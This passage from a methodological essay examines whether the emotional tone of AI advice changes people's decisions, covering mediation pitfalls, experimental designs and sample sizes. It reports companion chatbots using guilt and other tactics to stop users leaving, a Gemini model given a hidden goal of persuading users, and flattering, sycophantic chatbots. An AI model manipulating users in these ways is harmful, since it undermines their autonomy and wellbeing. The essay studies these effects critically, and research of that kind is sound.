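A machine can also change what people do by making them feel an emotion it hasn't displayed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted briefly with chatbots on six popular apps, and then said it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the chatbot used one of six tactics to prolong the conversation, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that it had more to say.

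De Freitas and colleagues then tested the same tactics in controlled chats. Across four experiments with 3,300 American adults, the tactics increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. The mediation tests supported curiosity and anger as explanations, but not enjoyment. The anger came from *reactance*, resentment at a threat to one's freedom.

A chatbot that begs a user to stay isn't displaying anger, so a user who gets angry hasn't caught its emotion. A user who is curious about an unfinished message is reacting to its words. So the tactics may have worked through feelings, but not through contagion. Researchers who had asked only whether users felt something, and whether that feeling predicted staying, could easily have mistaken this for emotional contagion.

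"Staying" also covers different kinds of behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues measured time, messages and words, so a furious reply telling the chatbot to stop would count as engagement. The same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. The researchers randomly assigned the farewells people received, but couldn't randomly assign who got angry or curious.

### Laughter in a virtual comedy club

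In *Laughing Together*, Mair, Mostajeran and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in an experiment meant to test contagion. Twenty people wearing headsets sat in a virtual comedy club, heard 16 short jokes and rated each from 1 to 5. Up to five virtual characters shared each participant's table. After each joke they stayed quiet, giggled or laughed loudly, while the laughter from the rest of the club stayed the same. The headset tracked how far the corners of the participant's mouth turned up.

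Each step up in the characters' laughter raised the ratings by about 0.21 points. The main analysis found a clear effect, although a simpler one did not (p = 0.105). Each step also raised smiling by 4.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and each point of smiling went with a rating 0.022 points higher. In the two-link model, the effect through smiling is

4.8 × 0.022 ≈ 0.11 points,

or about half of the total. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval for this share that runs from 20% to more than 200%. Mair and colleagues concluded that the characters' laughter was contagious, and that participants' own smiles then made the jokes seem funnier.

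But people also smile because they find a joke funny. The laughter could have convinced participants that a joke was good, and they could then have smiled and rated it highly. The figures would look the same, even though the judgement caused the smile rather than the reverse. Mair and colleagues also had no direct measure of feeling, because they didn't ask people about their mood after each joke.

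The laughter mainly influenced people who scored high on a questionnaire about conformity. Mair and colleagues take this to mean that contagion depends on a person's readiness to conform, but such people may have smiled and rated the jokes to fit in. Social pressure seems less likely because people gave their ratings privately and the effect didn't clearly grow with the number of characters at the table. However, 20 people are too few to settle either question. They also completed the questionnaire after the show, so those who had noticed themselves going along with the laughter might have described themselves as more conformist.

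### How a mediation test can credit the wrong cause

Mair and colleagues randomized only the laughter, so they could estimate its effects on smiling and on ratings, but not the effect of smiling on ratings. Similarly, when a study doesn't randomize mood, a test can indicate that mood had an effect when it didn't.

Suppose 400 people ask an assistant about the mining shares. Half of them hear a warm voice and half hear a flat one, with the same words. The warm voice improves mood by half a standard deviation. It also makes the assistant seem more competent, again by half a standard deviation. Each standard deviation of perceived competence leads people to invest £200 more, while mood has no effect on investment at all. The warm voice therefore raises the average investment by

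0.5 × £200 = £100,

all of it through competence.

The researcher measures mood but doesn't think to ask about competence. A standard mediation test then compares people who heard the same voice, to see whether the happier ones invested more. They did, because people who think well of an assistant also tend to be in a better mood while using it. Suppose that, among people who heard the same voice, those whose mood is one standard deviation better rate the assistant's competence half a standard deviation higher. They will invest 0.5 × £200 = £100 more, and the test treats this as the effect of mood. Since the warm voice raises mood by half a standard deviation, the estimated effect through mood is

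0.5 × £100 = £50.

The researcher would report that mood explains half of the voice's effect, when it actually explains none. If the amounts invested have a standard deviation of £500, this false result would usually be statistically significant with 200 people in each group. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

The size of the error follows a simple rule:

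estimated effect of mood = true effect of mood + (effect of competence × rise in competence with mood)

The last term is zero only if mood and perceived competence are unrelated among people who heard the same voice. That is unlikely, because a competent assistant is reassuring and some people give high ratings to everything. The error could also make the test miss a real effect of mood, if cheerful people were more suspicious of the assistant.

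Measuring mood before the choice rules out the possibility that people felt better because of what they chose. But they could also have formed a view of the assistant's competence by then, so mood still may not be the cause. Tests whose results support inference as the explanation have the same weakness, including the one in which the effect of a virtual partner's smile in the prisoner's dilemma was attributed to players' beliefs.

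### Designs that separate mood from inference

One solution is to vary mood at random as well. Before talking to the assistant, half the people assigned to each voice watch a cheerful film and the other half a neutral one. Suppose the cheerful film improves mood by one standard deviation and raises investment by £20. A warm voice that improves mood by half as much should then add about £10 through mood. If it adds £100, most of the effect must come from something else. This assumes that mood affects investment the same way whether it comes from a film or a voice.

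The experimenter can also give users another explanation for their mood, as Schwarz and Clore's interviewers did by asking about the weather. Everyone hears quiet background music, and the experimenter tells half of them that it tends to make people cheerful. This explanation should weaken the effect of the warm voice if users have been mistaking their mood for an opinion of the shares, but not if they have been treating warmth as a sign of competence. Attributing their mood to the music is safer than attributing it to the voice, because users who hear that a voice is designed to cheer them up may stop trusting the assistant. If the remark about the music has no effect, mood could still be the cause, since it might also work by bringing past successes to mind.

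A third approach is to make the tone irrelevant and let users see that it is. They watch a random draw select the assistant's voice before the assistant has received any information about the shares, so they know that its warmth isn't evidence about the shares. An effect that depends on inference should then disappear, while a caught mood should still influence the choice. Harjunen and colleagues showed their expressions at random, but the players had no clear way to know this. Some users might still treat a warm voice as a competent one out of habit. Others might pay less attention to the voice and so catch less of its mood, so the experimenter would still need to measure mood.

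Researchers can also change what people believe about a voice while keeping the sound the same. Fan and Liu, in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, played emotional voice clips to 53 people in China. They told about half of them that every clip was human and the rest that every clip came from an AI, though both groups heard a mixture. People who thought the speaker was human trusted it 1.16 points more on a seven-point scale and were more willing to follow advice and donate money. The difference must have started with the label, but the people who thought the speaker was human also reported more empathy, so the belief may have affected their decisions partly by changing what they felt.

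Fan and Liu changed participants' beliefs about who was speaking. A more direct test of inference would change what users believe the tone means. The experimenter could tell some users that the assistant sounds warmer when it has stronger evidence, and tell others that its tone varies at random.

Researchers should also measure what users infer about the assistant, as well as how they feel, by asking how competent, confident and honest it seemed. In the example of the mining shares, a perfect measure of perceived competence would reduce the estimated effect through mood from £50 to zero. But if random error made up 30% of the variation in competence ratings, the estimate would still be about £18. Asking several questions about competence would reduce this error. Asking them before the choice could make people think harder about the assistant, so some participants should answer them only afterwards.

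The table gives the predictions for the warm voice's effect on investment.

| Change to the experiment | If mood causes the effect | If inference causes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A film improves mood beforehand | People invest more, even with a flat voice | Little change |
| Users learn that music is lifting their mood | The voice's effect shrinks, if they were mistaking mood for a view of the shares | The effect stays the same |
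| Users watch a random draw select the voice | The effect remains | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| Users learn that a warmer tone means stronger evidence | Little change | The effect grows |

If both processes operate at once, as they may, each change would remove only part of the effect. On the sceptical view, a warm voice should add little in any of these conditions. Pressure could still matter when an expression shows what a group thinks, as laughter does. If so, the laughing characters should influence people more when those people have to announce their ratings to everyone at the table.

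## How to test whether the emotional tone of AI advice affects decisions

Suppose the company behind the voice assistant wants to know whether its bright voice leads customers into worse investments. Its researchers could play some customers a bright voice and others a flat one, and count how many in each group follow the advice. But even if more customers followed the bright voice, the company couldn't tell whether they ended up better or worse off without knowing whether the advice was good.

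### Crossing tone with good and bad advice

A better experiment varies the tone and the quality of the advice separately. Researchers randomly assign each participant a warm or a neutral voice, and the assistant gives good advice on some investments and bad advice on others. Another group makes the same decisions without advice. The researchers can then estimate how tone affects decisions when the advice is good and when it is bad, and check whether people would have decided better on their own.

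Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a design close to this one. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly, in a warm tone for some participants and a neutral tone for others. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had a language model rewrite the neutral answers in a warm style, with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!"

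Yazan and colleagues found that warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing with a chatbot's wrong answer by 2.05 (p = 0.030) and with a right answer by 1.93 (p = 0.057). They conclude that warmth makes people agree more with a chatbot that is wrong. However, the two effects are almost the same size, and only the p-values fall on different sides of 0.05, so the results give no reason to think that warmth increases agreement more for wrong answers than for right ones.

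The analysis also controlled for participants' trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured after the task. If the warm chatbot increased trust and trust increased agreement, this adjustment would have removed part of the effect they were looking for. They didn't measure mood or include a group without a chatbot.

It is hard to change the tone of advice without changing its content. Su's student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, compared a supportive chatbot with a precise one in conversations about online security and face masks. The supportive reply about security is more than four times as long as the precise one and includes several questions for the user. Any difference in trust could therefore come from the length or the questions rather than the sympathy. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding unemotional text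 to the neutral version until the lengths match. They can also ask a separate panel whether both versions state the same facts with the same confidence.

Participants who receive bad advice also need a debriefing before they leave. After the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers told participants that their adviser might have been instructed to mislead them, and showed them the correct answers beside their own.

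### Why agreement is a poor measure

Suppose people who hear the neutral voice accept 70% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, while people who hear the warm voice accept 80% and 50%. The warm voice would have made people more likely to accept advice but no better at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points in both groups.

A decision is right if the person accepts good advice or rejects bad advice, so the effect of the warm voice on right decisions depends on how often the assistant's advice is good.

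| Share of advice that is good | Agreement, neutral → warm | Right decisions, neutral → warm |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.5% → 72.5% | 67.5% → 72.5% |
| 50% | 55% → 65% | 65% → 65% |
| 25% | 47.5% → 57.5% | 62.5% → 57.5% |

A company that tested a warm voice only with a reliable assistant would conclude that warmth improves decisions, but the same voice would make decisions worse on any subject where the assistant is usually wrong.

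An experiment on used-car prices produced a similar pattern without varying tone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall advice, while others also saw its separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications, with explanations. The extra detail raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 43.8% to 35.4%.

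The share of right decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the AI was usually right. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the share would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%. With an AI that was right a quarter of the time, it would have fallen from 49.8% to 45.9%.

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Some measures use only cases in which a person's first answer differs from the advice. Researchers count how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who start out right resist wrong advice. This avoids giving the AI credit when a person would have chosen the same answer anyway. These measures require participants to answer before they see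 the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures reliance in payoffs. It distinguishes between the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely overall and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. In the example above, the warm voice changes how often people follow the assistant, but not how well they tell good advice from bad.

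People can also follow advice partway. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared treatment choices made with and without AI, for both good and poor advice. Some participants chose a treatment close to one the AI had mentioned, but with a slightly different amount of fluid or of drugs to raise blood pressure. This partial agreement, which a simple count of agreement would not have captured, helped preserve the quality of decisions when the advice was poor.

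### Measuring how far people move

When the decision is an amount, researchers can use the weight of advice, the share of the distance that a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. Suppose a share is really worth 100p and a participant's first estimate is 80p. Good advice puts the value at 110p, and bad advice puts it at 40p. The participant gives advice a weight of 0.3 if the voice is neutral and 0.5 if it is warm. After good advice in a warm voice, for example, the final estimate is

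80 + 0.5 × (110 − 80) = 95p.

| | Final estimate after good advice | Final estimate after bad advice | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 80p | 80p | 20p |
| Neutral voice | 89p | 68p | 21.5p |
| Warm voice | 95p | 60p | 22.5p |

The warm voice moves the participant's estimate closer to the truth when the advice is good and further from it when the advice is bad, making it slightly worse on average. The no-advice row also shows that this participant would have done better without the assistant, which could not be seen by comparing only the two voices.

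Participants should give a first estimate before they hear the assistant, so that its tone can't affect that estimate. But writing down a number may make people reluctant to change it, so researchers should have some participants skip this step and then compare the two groups' final answers.

### Paid choices and the right amount of risk

Many studies of advice measure only what people say. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested financial advisers with more or less human-like designs on 1,256 people. Participants who thought an adviser more human-like also trusted it more, and those who trusted it more tended to perceive less risk. But someone can say that an investment feels safe and still leave their money in the bank. Su's participants only said how likely they would be to follow the advice if they were a character in a story.

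Paying people according to their choices gives them a reason to decide carefully rather than please the experimenter. It also lets the experimenter work out which choice was best, which matters because taking more risk isn't harmful in itself. In the balloon game, for example, students earned more if a robot urged them to take more risk.

An investment game that Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, adapted from experiments on people has a clear best choice. A bond always pays $3. A stock pays either $10 or −$10. If it is a good stock, it pays $10 three times in four, for an average of $5. If it is a bad one, it pays $10 only one time in four, for an average of −$5. Let q be the probability that the stock is good. Its average payoff in dollars is then

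5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5,

which is more than the bond's $3 only if q is above 80%.

The player starts with no idea whether the stock is good, so q is 50%. If the stock then pays $10 once, q rises to 75% and the average payoff to $2.50, so the bond is still better. If the stock pays $10 again, q rises to 90% and the average payoff to $4. A cheerful voice that persuaded people to buy the stock at that point would increase their average winnings by $1, but at the start of the game it would reduce them by $3. A cautious person could still sensibly prefer the bond at 90%, so the researchers should also measure how much risk each participant accepts without advice.

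### When to ask about feelings

Asking people about their mood just before a choice can weaken the mood's influence on it, but if researchers ask afterwards, the mood may have faded or the choice may have changed it. One solution is to have everyone rate their mood before meeting the assistant, then randomly assign them to rate it again just before the choice, just after it, or not at all. If people who rated their mood just before choosing make different choices from those who gave no second rating, the question has affected the decision.

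Researchers should also ask about more than mood. In a three-week trial of 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that a flattering chatbot narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from AI and from friends and family. In the mediation analysis, positive feelings accounted for 34% of this effect, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and feeling understood for 59%. These shares add up to 141%, so they must overlap. A researcher who had measured only mood would have reported that it explained a third of the effect. The trial also measured where people preferred to seek advice, not what they decided after receiving it.

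### How many people the experiment needs

An experiment needs about 15.7/d² people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. Suppose the warm voice improves mood by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood raises investment by 0.1 standard deviations. The voice then raises investment through mood by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations, or £15 if the standard deviation of investment is £500.

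| What the experiment tests | Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The voice's effect on mood | 0.3 | 175 |
| The effect on investment of a film that raises mood by one standard deviation | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| The voice's total effect on investment, if mood is the only cause | 0.03 | 17,400 |
| The voice's total effect on investment, if it also changes what people infer | 0.2 | 390 |

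Testing the two links in separate experiments would take about 3,500 people in total, compared with nearly 35,000 to test the total effect of 0.03 directly. If each experiment has an 80% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 64%. Raising each chance to 90% brings the joint chance to 81%, but takes about 235 people per group in the voice experiment and 2,100 per group in the film experiment, or 4,700 in total. The smaller sample again depends on the assumption that moods from films and voices have the same effect on investment.

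With 400 people per group, a single experiment could probably detect both the link from voice to mood and the link from mood to investment, by measuring mood after people hear the voice and correlating it with investment. But because the second link would be only a correlation, researchers could mistake an effect of perceived competence for an effect of mood.

Testing whether warmth has a different effect on good and bad advice also takes more people. Suppose warmth increases reliance on bad advice by 0.2 standard deviations and doesn't affect reliance on good advice. If each person hears one voice and one kind of advice, detecting the difference takes about 785 people in each of the four combinations, or 3,140 in total. That is four times as many as it takes to detect an overall effect of 0.2. Giving each person both good and bad advice usually reduces the number, because researchers can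 compare how the same person responds to each.

### Showing that tone doesn't matter

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't justify a company's claim that its assistant's tone has no meaningful effect. For example, Mishra and colleagues found that showing the separate assessments raised the share of right decisions by 2.2 percentage points, which wasn't significant. But the published figures imply a 90% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 4.6 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large as the estimate. The researchers correctly say that such results limit how large an effect could be but don't show that there is none.

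An *equivalence test* can support the company's claim. Before the experiment, the company chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say £50 in either direction. Afterwards it calculates the 90% confidence interval for the effect of tone. If the whole interval lies between −£50 and £50, the company can conclude that any average effect is smaller than £50.

Suppose people who hear the warm voice invest £10 more on average. With 100 people per group, the interval runs from −£106 to £126, and the company can't conclude anything useful. With 1,710 per group, it runs from about −£18 to £38, which supports the claim. The study needs roughly that many people per group to have an 80% chance of passing the test if tone has no effect. Halving the limit to £25 would require four times as many, about 6,850 per group.

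An effect can be statistically significant and still pass the test. With 17,400 people per group, a difference of £15 would have an interval from about £6 to £24, so the company would have found a real effect that is smaller than its £50 limit. Whether £50 is a sensible limit depends on how often people use the assistant and how much they can afford to lose. The company should publish the limit before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose one wide enough to pass.

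### When the user's mood changes the advice

In a live chat, tone can also affect a decision by changing what the assistant writes next. Suppose a warm assistant cheers a user up, the user thanks it enthusiastically, and the assistant then writes a more persuasive answer. If the user invests more as a result, this will appear in the mediation model as an effect of mood, even though the mood changed the advice rather than how the user judged it.

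Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, tested whether users' emotions affect what ChatGPT writes. They asked American supervisors to use GPT-4o to draft a public statement about an unsafe toy, then ask twice for improvements. The researchers told some to praise the model, some to express anger, some to blame it and say it should be ashamed, and the rest to stay neutral. Raters who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the improvement from 1 to 5.

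| Users' tone | Average improvement | Clearly different from neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | – |
| Praise | 3.70 | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| Anger | 3.53 | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Blame | 3.32 | No (p = 0.257) |

Praise and anger both led to better answers, so the pleasantness of the user's emotion can't explain the result. The emotional messages may have conveyed more about what the user wanted. Bernays and colleagues also excluded 64 of the 200 participants for not following the instructions. If some tones were harder to combine with a clear request, the remaining groups may have differed in more than tone.

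The participants then asked the model whether the company should warn customers about the toy if doing so might bankrupt it. The results are hard to interpret because the paper's summary doesn't match its detailed results. According to the summary, anger made the model give less priority to the company's interests, and blame made it stress the public interest more. In the detailed results, anger made it stress the public interest less (2.65, compared with 3.36 for neutral users), and blame made it stress the company's interests less (1.08, compared with 1.78). The overall differences between groups weren't quite significant for either measure (p = 0.053 and 0.056).

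The scores are also doubtful. GPT-4o rated the answers, supposedly on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average score for blame was 1.08, with a reported standard deviation of 0.99. On that scale, scores with an average of 1.08 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.6. Either GPT-4o gave some scores below 1 or the published figures contain a mistake.

Finally, the participants replied without AI to an email from an employee who had forgotten to test a product. Raters found more negative emotion in the replies of people who had blamed ChatGPT than in those of people who had praised it (2.21 versus 1.38 out of 5), and more hostility (2.08 versus 1.21). But Bernays and colleagues report no clear difference between either group and the neutral one, so perhaps praising the model made people kinder. These participants had expressed an emotion on instruction rather than caught one from the machine,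 and they may have carried the mood or just the writing style into the email.

Zheng found that irrelevant emotional material can change a model's investment choices. Eight GPT models played the game with the bond and the stock, and before each choice they described the memories that a picture brought to mind. They were told that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment, but they chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. Their estimates of the probability that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values.

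At the start of the game, when the stock pays $0 on average and the bond pays $3, a shift of that size would cost about 50 cents per decision. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 series than in older models. The models were choosing for themselves rather than advising a person, and Zheng varied pictures, not users' emotions. But a user who uploads holiday photos before asking about stocks could conceivably get riskier advice than one who uploads a picture of a flooded kitchen.

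An experimenter needs no participants to test whether the tone of a question changes a model's advice. They can send the model the same question in cheerful, neutral and angry wording and compare the amounts it recommends. It also helps to ask the model to estimate the odds, since Zheng's models changed their choices without changing their estimates.

The simplest protection in a study with participants is to write the assistant's replies in advance, though this makes the conversation less realistic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by contrast, people described a real conflict from their own lives and led the conversation for eight messages, so no two people read the same replies. A compromise is to use two models. One drafts the reply from an unemotional paraphrase of the user's message, and the other rewrites it in a warm or neutral tone.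 Researchers could also record live conversations and play them to new participants in both tones.

### What current evaluations and rules cover

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* includes several parts of this design. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them, while a comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then chose whether to stake a real bonus on their plan.

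The evaluation doesn't isolate tone. The chatbot and the cards differed in content as well as manner. The researchers varied whether they told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, rather than how it expressed emotion. In the policy task, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not, but the two versions didn't differ clearly in how much they changed people's views or actions. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions. The investment task measures how far people moved towards the fund the model promoted, which isn't necessarily a worse investment. To isolate tone, the researchers could give two groups the model's arguments in the same words, one in a warm voice and one in a neutral voice.

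OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. The emotional reliance tests assess whether the model's replies encourage an unhealthy attachment, not what users decide.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would have required providers to intervene when users showed signs of emotional dependence.

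An experiment on tone could produce evidence relevant to the European ban, but the ban's threshold of significant harm is hard to apply to small average effects. If a voice led each of a million customers to lose £15, they would lose £15 million in total, but few people would call a £15 loss significant harm.
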